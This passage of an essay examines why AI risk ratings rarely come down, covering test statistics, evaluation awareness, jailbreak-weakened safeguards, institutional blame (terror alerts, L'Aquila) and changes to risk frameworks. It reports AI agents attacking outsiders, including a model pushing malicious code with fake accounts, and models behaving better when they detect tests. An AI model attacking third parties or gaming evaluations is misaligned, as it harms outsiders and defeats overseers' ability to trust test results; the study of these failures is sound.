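The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published examples of both kinds of evidence. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. The models might still do so rarely, or in situations the researchers did not try.

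A single test run was enough to settle a similar question, whether the AI models being tested ever attack outsiders. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test in July 2026 in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. The project never accepted the code, and AISI found no real harm.

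An incident like this shows that anyone who assumed the risk was zero was wrong, which is often enough to raise a gauge. It doesn't show that the risk has risen, because earlier models might have done the same in the same test.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose one expert puts the chance of a serious incident at 1 percent a month and another puts it at 5 percent. An incident is five times as likely if the second expert is right. A quiet month, one with no incident, has a probability of 99 percent if the first expert is right and 95 percent if the second is, so it favours the first by a factor of only 1.04. Cancelling out the evidence from one incident would take 39 quiet months, more than three years.

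A clean set of tests has a similar limit. If a model does something harmful in a share p of trials, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Three hundred trials without harm support only the claim that a model does harm in fewer than 1 percent of tasks. A model that did harm once in every 200 tasks would still complete 300 trials without harm about 22 percent of the time. Over a million tasks, it would do harm about 5,000 times.

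The trials also have to be independent. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often models would attack outsiders (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 never did so in 300 runs, three for each challenge. If all 300 runs were independent, that would suggest a rate below 1 percent, but if the three runs of a challenge always turned out alike, there were in effect only 100 trials, and the upper limit would be 3 percent.

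Showing that a rate has fallen takes many more trials. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop from 2 to 1 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, testers need roughly

7.85 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

trials in each group. (The 7.85 comes from the choice of 80 and 5 percent.) A rise from 1 to 2 percent takes just as many, so this part of the arithmetic doesn't favour bad news. The difference appears with the next step. A further doubling, from 2 to 4 percent, takes about 1,100 trials in each group, while a further halving, from 1 to 0.5 percent, takes about 4,700. The safer a model becomes, the more it costs to show the next improvement.

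These limits apply only to the situations that testers thought to include. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. When OpenAI's staff began using it, they saw new kinds of failure, and the company paused access. The tests run before deployment had missed these failures, and more trials of the same tests would not have revealed them.

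### When tests become too easy

A test of dangerous abilities can rule out a danger only while models fail it, because a model that can't do a simplified version of a dangerous task almost certainly can't do the real one. Once models pass, or saturate, the test, they might be able to do the real task, but the test doesn't establish that they can, because the real task is harder.

In 2026, Anthropic could no longer point to a low score to show that a model was below its threshold for automated research. Softer evidence, such as its staff survey, is easier to dispute.

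AISI expects the same to happen in cybersecurity. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) used simulated networks with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that such networks would no longer be useful for telling the most capable models apart. A model that gets through one might still fail against a well-defended company, but the test can't show whether it would.

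Even a failed test may be less reassuring than it looks, because the model might succeed with a larger computing budget. The model AISI tested did better the more computing it could use, up to the largest budget tried, 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

Testers can respond by building harder tests. OpenAI built one within weeks for GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, though that test helped confirm the danger.

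### When models recognise the test

The AISI researchers gave Claude models simulated challenges that started with a summary of failed attempts to break into a permitted target, then counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Newer models did this much less often, but the researchers couldn't say what had caused the fall.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason models gave for not attacking |
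|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
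| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The drop from Mythos 5 to the Claude models that followed it is far too large to be chance. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, and the newer models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment, because the newer models might simply have become better at detecting the test.

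Anthropic is more optimistic. It suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The reasons in the table fit that view, since the newer Claude models mostly held back because they considered an attack harmful or outside their task. But a model that suspected someone was testing its conduct would probably give the same reasons. Both explanations could be partly right, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

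GPT-5.5 also never attacked, but this is less reassuring because practical obstacles were its main reason for holding back. OpenAI's more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra attacked in 7 and 32 percent of runs, and the researchers think growing ability might partly explain the increase. A score of zero from a model that couldn't carry out the attack is little evidence of what a stronger model would do.

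*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small experiment that directly tested the effect of a model's awareness of being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 percent). Fable 5.2 also had by far the lowest cheating rate on peralice's wider set of such tasks, yet it still cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark with exploitable flaws. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, anyone who compared the two models only in tests the models could recognise would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

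OpenAI has the same problem. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses evaluation awareness among the limits of its tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), the company says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect.

But awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its results substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. Some poor test results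 may therefore exaggerate the danger, and a model's score could improve just because it got better at guessing what the testers want.

Models can also misbehave because they think their surroundings aren't real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have been more careful on a real network. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in such cases as important evidence, because in the July incident Mythos 5 had wrongly described a real developer as part of the simulation. The advice is sensible, but it means that when a model suspects a test, testers discount a good result and still count a bad one. A gauge based on their findings will rise more readily than it falls, even if nobody has a motive to exaggerate.

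### Why some reductions don't last

Some risks are hard to reduce once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter, withdraw the model or search its records for misuse, but a developer can't do any of this with copies that other people have downloaded. It also can't treat months without known misuse as evidence that the risk has fallen, because it doesn't see how people use those copies. The danger may still fall if, for example, software makers fix the flaws that the model could exploit.

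Developers can try to make such models safer before release by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models and was selective, but that the protection might not survive fine-tuning, which is further training by someone who has the weights. A test on release day could therefore show a real reduction in risk that a user later reverses.

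Safeguards on a company's own servers can also weaken without any change to them, because attackers learn. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for even the best-defended systems. If a filter stops 95 of every 100 misuse attempts when a company tests it, and a new trick later cuts that to 80, four times as many attempts succeed.

The measured strength of a safeguard is closer to an upper bound until the company improves it, whereas OpenAI treats a measured capability as a lower bound. Treating either figure as exact could therefore make the danger look smaller than it is.

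### Where researchers have measured a fall

Some improvements can still be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods significantly reduced all ten while largely preserving the models' general abilities.

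For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. If a model originally behaved honestly in 60 percent of tests, closing 85 percent of the gap would take it to 94 percent.

Several features of the study made these falls measurable. Public benchmarks already defined each failure, so the researchers did not have to decide afterwards what counted as an improvement. They could compare the same model before and after training, and they could run many tests because small models need little compute. They also checked the best methods on benchmarks withheld from the automated researchers, in simulated conversations, and on models more than four times as large. These checks make it less likely that the automated researchers had only taught the models to pass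 particular tests.

A drop is also easier to detect when the starting rate is high. By the same formula, detecting a drop from 40 to 10 percent takes about 30 trials in each group, compared with 2,300 for a drop from 2 to 1 percent.

A before-and-after test of one safeguard can work in the same way. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in a simulation, adding to Mythos 5's notes 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was real and had nothing to do with the test. The model continued its attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. Because the model and the situation stayed the same, the researchers could attribute the drop to the instruction. Continuing in 12 percent of runs despite an explicit order to stop is still alarming.

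Such results are harder to extend to AI risk as a whole. Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks could already measure, and the most capable models are more likely to recognise a benchmark. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that handing alignment research to AI agents could lead people to believe that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic's overall rating for misalignment also has to cover forms that nobody has discovered yet, which have no earlier rate for comparison.

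## Why do institutions hesitate to lower a warning?

An institution with good evidence that a risk has fallen must still decide whether that evidence is strong enough to act on. Missing a disaster usually does far more harm than warning needlessly, so a careful institution will keep a warning in place even when disaster is unlikely. But the people who decide also have careers, lawsuits and products to think about. These concerns can make them wait much longer than necessary to lower a warning, or give them a reason not to warn at all.

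### When a warning should come down

Suppose a needless warning costs c, a missed disaster costs m, and a warning would prevent the damage. If the probability of disaster is p, keeping the warning wastes c with probability 1 − p, and lowering it costs m with probability p. Lowering is cheaper on average when

p × m < (1 − p) × c, which means p < c/(c + m).

If m is 20 times c, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8 percent. An official who bears a tenth of the harm from a needless warning but all the blame for a miss has a threshold of 0.1/20.1, or about 0.5 percent.

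If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50 percent. The drop from 50 to 4.8 percent is prudence, because it reflects harm to the public. The further drop to 0.5 percent is self-protection. At a probability of 2 percent, for example, the average harm to the public is 0.98 if the warning stays and 0.4 if it is lowered, so it should be lowered. The official keeps it because, for him or her, the figure for keeping it is only 0.098, which is less than 0.4.

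A low threshold doesn't by itself make a warning harder to lower than to raise, because the same threshold applies in both directions. The thresholds differ if people blame an official more for lowering a warning than for never having raised it. If the blame were twice as great, the official would raise the warning at 0.5 percent but lower it only at about 0.25 percent.

With AI, m could be enormous. If a catastrophe did 10,000 times as much harm as a needless warning, the threshold for warning would be 0.01 percent, and testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without harm to show that a rate was that low. Caution alone might then justify keeping a warning up indefinitely. But m should include only the harm that the warning would prevent. If a catastrophe did 20 times as much harm as a needless warning, and the warning would prevent a quarter of it, m would fall from 20 to 5 and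 the threshold would rise from 4.8 to about 17 percent. A clock that triggers no action may prevent very little harm, so the size of the possible catastrophe is a weak reason for never moving it back.

### The American colour codes

The United States introduced a colour-coded terrorism alert in March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September. Its levels were green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The alert started at yellow and never went lower before the government replaced the system in 2011. Carafano and Zuckerman (2010), in *The Current Threat Level*, count 17 changes. The official chronology from the Department of Homeland Security lists 16, eight up and eight down, so the higher figure probably includes the launch.

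| Raised | Where | Days until lowered | Main reasons officials gave for lowering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2002 | Whole country | 14 | The anniversary of the attacks had passed |
| 7 February 2003 | Whole country | 20 | The end of the Hajj had passed |
| 17 March 2003 | Whole country | 30 | A review of the intelligence |
| 20 May 2003 | Whole country | 10 | Fewer warning signs, and a public holiday had passed |
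| 21 December 2003 | Whole country | 19 | The holiday season had passed |
| 1 August 2004 | Finance in three areas | 101 | Permanent protection was in place |
| 7 July 2005 | Mass transit | 36 | Long-term security measures |
| 10 August 2006 | Aviation | 3, for flights from Britain only | Red became orange, the level for all other flights |

Officials lowered the alert within a month whenever it covered the whole country. In four cases they could point to a date that had passed. In 2004 and 2005 they pointed to new security measures, which let them lower the level without saying terrorists had become less dangerous. The aviation alert had no such end point, and more than four years later the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) page still showed orange for all flights.

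The yellow baseline had no end point either, because it didn't depend on any particular plot. The security writer Schneier (2011), in *Why Terror Alert Codes Never Made Sense*, thought going below yellow was "politically impossible", since the department would have taken the blame for any attack at blue or green. He inferred this from the incentives. The Homeland Security Advisory System Task Force (2009) had better evidence, because it had heard from both former secretaries of homeland security. The task force also found that it was "institutionally difficult for the Department to lower a threat level".

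The department also didn't bear the full cost of its alerts. Carafano and Zuckerman cite estimates that each week at orange cost the federal government $1 billion, before counting the costs to states, cities, travel and tourism. If an orange alert could prevent an attack that would do $100 billion in damage, the federal cost alone would justify lowering the alert once the weekly chance of such an attack fell below about 1 percent. The $1 billion estimate may be too high, though, because federal agencies told government auditors that going from yellow to orange barely changed what they did, according to the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Terrorism Threats to Improve Public Safety*.

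The task force wrote that the level "more easily moves up than comes down", but by then it had stopped moving up as well. The Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe* reported that the national alert stayed at yellow, where it had been for years, after investigators discovered an alleged bomb plot in 2009. Raising it was also politically risky. Shapiro and Cohen's *Color Bind* (2007), an article on why the system failed, cites a 2004 survey in which 38 percent of likely voters believed that the government might use the alerts for political reasons.

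The task force wanted to make blue the normal level, cut the levels from five to three, and have every alert return to blue within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up. It also wanted the government to explain after each alert what had happened to the threat. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records that when a member asked how the return would work, William Webster, who co-chaired the task force, answered that the burden would be on those who wanted to keep an alert raised.

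Such a rule changes who gets the blame, because officials can let an alert lapse by following the procedure but have to explain any extension. Three of the five nationwide alerts lasted longer than 15 days, so officials would have had to explain extending them.

In 2011 the government replaced the colours with alerts about specific threats, and by January 2016 it had not issued one. The country had in effect gone from yellow to no alert without any official announcing that the danger had fallen. Schneier expected people to accept a lower risk more easily "when no politician has to risk his job by formally admitting it".

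### London, 2005

British officials lowered their national threat level on 26 May 2005, six weeks before suicide bombers attacked London's transport system on 7 July. ISC (2006), a report by the parliamentary committee that oversees Britain's intelligence agencies, examined whether that decision was wrong.

From November 2003, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a body of intelligence experts and officials, kept the threat level at "severe (general)". Two quarterly reviews left it unchanged even though the centre knew of no current credible plot, because it thought some people under investigation were probably planning one. By May 2005, investigators had followed up these leads and discounted them. The centre lowered the level one step to "substantial", but said an attack "might well be mounted" without warning. The head of the Security Service said there had also been a mistaken belief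 that arrests in 2004 had weakened the terrorists.

The committee found the decision "not unreasonable" on the intelligence available, and suggested that even "substantial" may have been higher than it warranted. It also concluded that the change probably hadn't affected the chances of preventing the attacks. A separate threat level for land transport had already been at "substantial" for some time. Transport companies didn't change their security, and the government hadn't told them about the new national level. The Metropolitan Police said the change had made no material difference to its deployments.

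The lower level therefore probably did no harm, but it still drew criticism. After someone leaked the May report to the *New York Times*, commentators suggested that the agencies had seen no danger of an attack. They focused on the centre's judgement that no group currently had both the intent and the capability to attack, and few reported the warning that came with it. The case makes it unusually easy to tell self-protection from prudence, because blame was almost the only consequence of this "miss".

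The Independent's *Level of terrorist threat is lowered* reports that officials raised the level to "critical" after the bombings, then lowered it again two weeks later, on 21 July, hours before a second group tried and failed to carry out further attacks. They immediately put it back up, and later lowered it once more.

British officials continued to lower the level after these two experiences. Since August 2006, when the government began publishing the national level, it has gone up nine times and come down nine times. Officials set protective security separately from the threat level, which probably makes a lower level easier to announce. After the bombings, the committee recommended that officials state more clearly how much their intelligence might be missing. It did not ask for permanently high levels, and thought that a system reflecting only the worst case would arguably be of little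 use.

### L'Aquila, 2009

In Italy, seven officials and scientists were tried over a reassurance about earthquake risk. A long series of small earthquakes had frightened residents of L'Aquila, and after a stronger one on 30 March 2009, the head of the Civil Protection Department called a meeting of experts for the next day. According to Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed*, the seven men reportedly concluded that the tremors did not make a major earthquake more likely and that no action was needed. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed more than 300 people.

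In October 2012 a court convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison, two years more than the prosecutors had requested. The prosecutors had accused them of misleading the public, as *Distributing epistemic and practical risks* explains, not of failing to predict the earthquake. The experts were right that nobody could use such tremors to predict a large earthquake, but that was no reason to think the city was safe.

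In November 2014 the appeal court cleared the six scientists but only reduced the sentence of Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Civil Protection, to two years. Prosecutors had argued that his reassuring statements persuaded residents to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*. The Scientist's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter* reports that the judges found a proven link between an expert's words and some victims' actions only in his case. *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a statement by Italy's geophysics institute, INGV, confirms that the six acquittals became final in November 2015. The Supreme Court also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

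By then, the first verdict had already changed how Italian experts gave warnings. The BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* describes a night in January 2013 when Tuscan towns emptied hospitals and care homes and advised thousands of people to sleep in cars or shelters. No major earthquake came. Francesca Maffini, a Civil Protection spokesperson, said that scientists who thought a risk lay between zero and 40 percent would now report 40, even if they believed it was closer to zero. She blamed the trial itself as well as the verdict. If she was right, the later acquittals would have removed only part of the fear.

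This is the same self-protection as the official's in the decision rule, but here it distorts the probability itself, before anyone decides how to act on it. A minister may act prudently on the 40 percent figure and still order a needless evacuation. But the evidence comes from one frightening night and the opinions of officials who had reason to resent the convictions. The president of the geophysics institute also blamed poor communication between the authorities, and the escalation began with one council's tweet.

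### Clock-makers and researchers

IMD would lose little if its AI Safety Clock turned out to be too close to midnight. It releases no AI models, and nobody has to pay for new safeguards when the hands move. Attention could therefore influence its decisions more than it would a government's.

News outlets often prefer the alarming part of a mixed story. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, the risks it listed included losing key staff and failing to meet regulations, but the Associated Press, Axios and Fortune all led with the danger to humanity. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the list the wildest in the history of such filings. But newspapers also reported in 2025 that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his dates for AGI later, and some exaggerated the change, according to the AI Futures Project. These examples don't show that moving a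 clock backward would get less coverage than moving it forward. The AI Safety Clock's first backward move might well get more, because it would be a surprise.

Advocacy groups have a mixed record too. The Future of Life Institute has mostly raised its grades for AI companies, but it can do so without ending its warning because even the highest grades are mediocre.

Researchers risk their reputations when they announce that a danger has passed, because they can be proved wrong in a day. If they instead give a 50 percent chance of extinction with no deadline, no number of safe years can prove them wrong. They can also avoid the risk by not giving an overall judgement. After the L'Aquila convictions, the head of Italy's geophysics institute said that scientists should limit themselves to their results and interpretations. The *International AI Safety Report* likewise gives no overall score,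 though there may be other reasons for this, such as disagreement among its panel members.

### Legal exposure

AI companies can get into legal trouble for understating a danger. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the AI law SB 53, a developer of advanced models may not make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. The wording also covers exaggeration, but a company that exaggerates is less likely to face victims in court.

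The law probably gives companies only a weak reason to keep ratings high. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a company that documents its evidence before lowering a rating should have a defence. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, legislators added this exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is small for companies with revenues in the tens of billions.

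A reader of the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* pointed out that companies may also find it safest to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The law limits this by requiring some publications. But according to the Assembly's analysis, legislators removed a requirement to publish risk assessments of models that developers use only internally. The state receives confidential summaries instead, so the public would not see some risk readings, whether they rose or fell.

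Securities law gives companies a stronger reason to warn. A company that sells shares must tell investors what could go wrong, and they may sue if it leaves out something important. They have much less reason to sue if it warns of a disaster that never comes. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to risks, while SpaceX used 38 of more than 250. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that it also told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

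The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is poor evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thinks AI is. By Mills's figures, the section ran to about 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's. But the risk section from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, ran to 50,400. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic wrote at such length about dangers to shareholders and said little about dangers to everyone else.

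A prospectus also doesn't rate risks on a scale. Anthropic could name extinction as a possibility in October while rating the misalignment risk of its current models "low", because the extinction warning gives no probability and covers future systems. But the prospectus could still make it more awkward to lower the rating later. If Anthropic lowered it to "very low" and a serious incident followed, investors' lawyers would quote the new rating alongside the prospectus.

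### Why a company might rate its risk too low

The decision rule gives the opposite result when a warning costs the company money and a disaster mostly harms other people. Suppose a high rating would delay a profitable model. The company bears the entire loss from a needless delay, 1, but only a tenth of the loss from a disaster, or 2 of the 20. Its threshold is then 1/(1 + 2), or 33 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for the public. It would release the model at a 20 percent risk of disaster, which the public would consider reckless.

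So we should expect companies to warn freely where a warning does them little harm, as in a prospectus, and to rate themselves low where a higher rating would hold up a product. METR's finding that Anthropic's own report did not adequately support a "very low" rating fits this pattern. OpenAI's tiers fit it less well, because a high tier does not always hold up a product. The company put GPT-6 Astra in its highest cybersecurity tier and released it two days later.

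Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Anthropic responded by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

### Are the warnings marketing?

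Other critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful or themselves look responsible. An article in The State of AI argues that existential risk has been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because it set the company apart from its rivals and attracted employees such as Coxon, who joined because of its reputation for safety. The prospectus supports this view. Ortutay reports that Anthropic presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, which made the danger part of the case for investing.

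The State of AI contrasts this talk, which carries little risk for the speaker, with the prospectus, which the company wrote under legal liability. That liability makes the prospectus's warnings more careful, but not necessarily riskier to make, since leaving a risk out is the greater legal danger.

Anthropic gave better evidence of its sincerity when it disclosed facts that made its own products look worse. It reported that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, and that it had run models without their biological-weapons filters for eleven months. Coxon, who had just resigned in protest and had little reason to flatter the company, also said that its safety work was sincere, though hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. Experts with no AI to sell also expressed worry in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys.

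A warning can be both sincere and good for business. The most profitable message for a company with a reputation for safety would be that AI is dangerous but its own models are not. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic came close to saying this in September 2026, when he warned about human extinction but added that the risk from current models is low. An honest researcher who expected much more capable systems could say the same.

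Anthropic raised the misalignment rating of its own models in August 2026, about two months before it filed to sell shares, so marketing doesn't explain the change. A cut then would have been much harder to interpret, because the company would have had an obvious reason to announce one whether or not its models had become safer.

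## How do changes of unit, scale and scope hide improvement?

An institution willing to report an improvement can still publish a figure that doesn't show it, because it has changed what the figure covers or how finely it measures. Such changes can also hide a rise in danger, and some recent ones have made AI companies look safer.

### From minutes to seconds

In January 2020 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock from two minutes to 100 seconds before midnight, as the South China Morning Post reported. The clock had never been closer than two minutes, and the Bulletin had always set it in minutes or half-minutes. The moves since then look tiny beside those of the Cold War, though the difference is smaller if we measure each move as a share of the time remaining.

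| Year | Setting | Change | Share of time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 10 to 17 minutes | 7 minutes back | 70% |
| 2010 | 5 to 6 minutes | 1 minute back | 20% |
| 2020 | 120 to 100 seconds | 20 seconds forward | 17% |
| 2025 | 90 to 89 seconds | 1 second forward | 1.1% |
| 2026 | 89 to 85 seconds | 4 seconds forward | 4.5% |

The Bulletin doesn't calculate the clock's setting from a formula, so neither comparison is the correct one, but the choice affects how much an improvement shows. Starting from 85 seconds, repeating the 1991 move would set the clock to 8 minutes 25 seconds if the Bulletin added seven minutes, but to only about 2 minutes 25 seconds if it added 70 percent. Adding one minute, as in 2010, would also give 2 minutes 25 seconds. Depending on the method, the clock could therefore show the same time after some climate pledges as after an event like the end of the Cold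 War.

Setting the Doomsday Clock in seconds makes small improvements easier to show. At two minutes to midnight, a clock that moved only in whole minutes could go back by no less than 50 percent. Now it can go back by one second, or 1.2 percent. But such a small move would hardly look like good news. Even if the Bulletin moved the hands back 34 seconds, a 40 percent improvement, the clock would still be closer to midnight than at any time before 2020.

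The smaller units have also increased the number of forward moves. The Bulletin moved the clock forward four times between 2020 and 2026, but rounding to the nearest minute would have reduced these to one move. With the same rounding throughout, the record since 1991 would be eight moves forward and one back, instead of 12 and one. If both directions were equally likely, a record at least that lopsided would occur about once in 51 tries, compared with once in 585 for the actual record.

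### More threats on one clock

The Doomsday Clock began as a warning about nuclear war. *The Time is 100 Seconds to Midnight* (2020), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that the clock now covers climate change too. The Bulletin has also added "disruptive technologies", including AI.

Suppose a board rates nuclear danger at 10 points one year and 6 the next. In the second year it also starts to count climate change, which it rates at 4. The total is 10 in both years. If the climate danger was already 4 in the first year, the combined danger fell from 14 to 10 and the gauge did not show the drop. If the climate danger was new, the unchanged reading is right.

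AI is closer to a new danger, since most of its growth came after the Bulletin had begun to consider it. Climate change is closer to an old one, because greenhouse gases were already building up in 1991, when the clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight. If the board had counted them then, it might have set the clock closer to midnight. Comparing 17 minutes with 85 seconds therefore probably overstates how much the world has deteriorated.

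A factor added to a gauge can cancel progress even if it isn't a separate threat. In 2020 the Bulletin called information warfare a "threat multiplier" that made the nuclear and climate dangers worse. If a treaty cut the nuclear danger from 10 to 7 points while information warfare multiplied it by 1.5, the result would be 10.5 points.

The list has kept growing. The technology part of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) discusses AI, cuts to American research funding, satellites as military targets, and Golden Dome, a planned US missile shield. Some of this would also have belonged on a purely nuclear clock. The board describes Golden Dome as essentially a second round of Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s.

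How much a wider scope matters depends on how the board combines the threats. Suppose each threat is equally likely to get better or worse in a given year, independently and by the same amount. If the board adds up the changes, three threats are as likely as one to produce a net fall in risk. If it moves the clock back only when no threat has got worse, the chance of a backward move drops from one in two with one threat to one in eight with three. The only backward move since 1991 came in 2010, when the board saw progress on both nuclear weapons and climate. That is consistent with either rule, but it shows that a newly added threat can also improve and contribute to a backward move.

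### The levels OpenAI removed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) included a way to record improvement. It rated risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI planned to test each model without safeguards, repeat the tests with safeguards in place, and enter both results on a scorecard. It expected the second score to be lower in most cases. In the framework's hypothetical sample scorecard, persuasion and autonomy both fell from medium to low.

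The 2025 version dropped the two lower levels and the second score. OpenAI said that "low" and "medium" had played no operational part, and it called re-running the tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach". The second reason is good, because a model that refuses the test questions gets a low risk score even if an attacker could easily get around the refusal. The old second score could therefore have exaggerated safety.

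OpenAI now describes its safeguards in a separate report, which includes an assessment of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. This decision is closer to a pass-or-fail grade than a score. If stopping 90 percent of attacks is enough to pass, a safeguard that stops 99 percent gets the same verdict, even though it lets through only a tenth as many attacks.

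The first models released under the new version were o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025. OpenAI reported only that they did not reach High in any of the three remaining areas, so readers could no longer tell whether a model had moved up or down between low and medium.

Some of the changes made OpenAI's models look safer. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company's recent models had already reached "medium" in persuasion when it stopped scoring that area. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the risk through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The change removed a medium rating without making the models any less persuasive. In biology, under the 2023 version, a model was rated High if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. Under the 2025 version, such help counts only if the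 new threat is highly dangerous, in which case the model is rated Critical. A model that helped experts develop a weaker new threat would have been High in 2023 and might have no tier now.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI made the top level easier to reach. In 2023 a model could be Critical if it found and exploited unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. Since 2025 it has only had to do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems". When OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026, it said the model could exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. That matches the 2025 wording but may fall short of the 2023 wording. Both versions also let a model qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal, and Astra might have met that test. OpenAI's changelog doesn't mention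 the rewording. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* warned readers that the changelog was incomplete.

Critical is also the top of the scale, so OpenAI's tiers can't show any further rise in hacking ability after Astra.

Reusing the same words for different measures also caused confusion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones with safeguards. This makes the change look bigger than it was, because the 2023 limit applied to risk after safeguards, whereas "High" in the 2025 version describes capability before them. A highly capable model with good enough safeguards could have been released under either version. The 2025 version does leave more to OpenAI's judgement, because no score has to fall before release.

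### Anthropic's new thresholds

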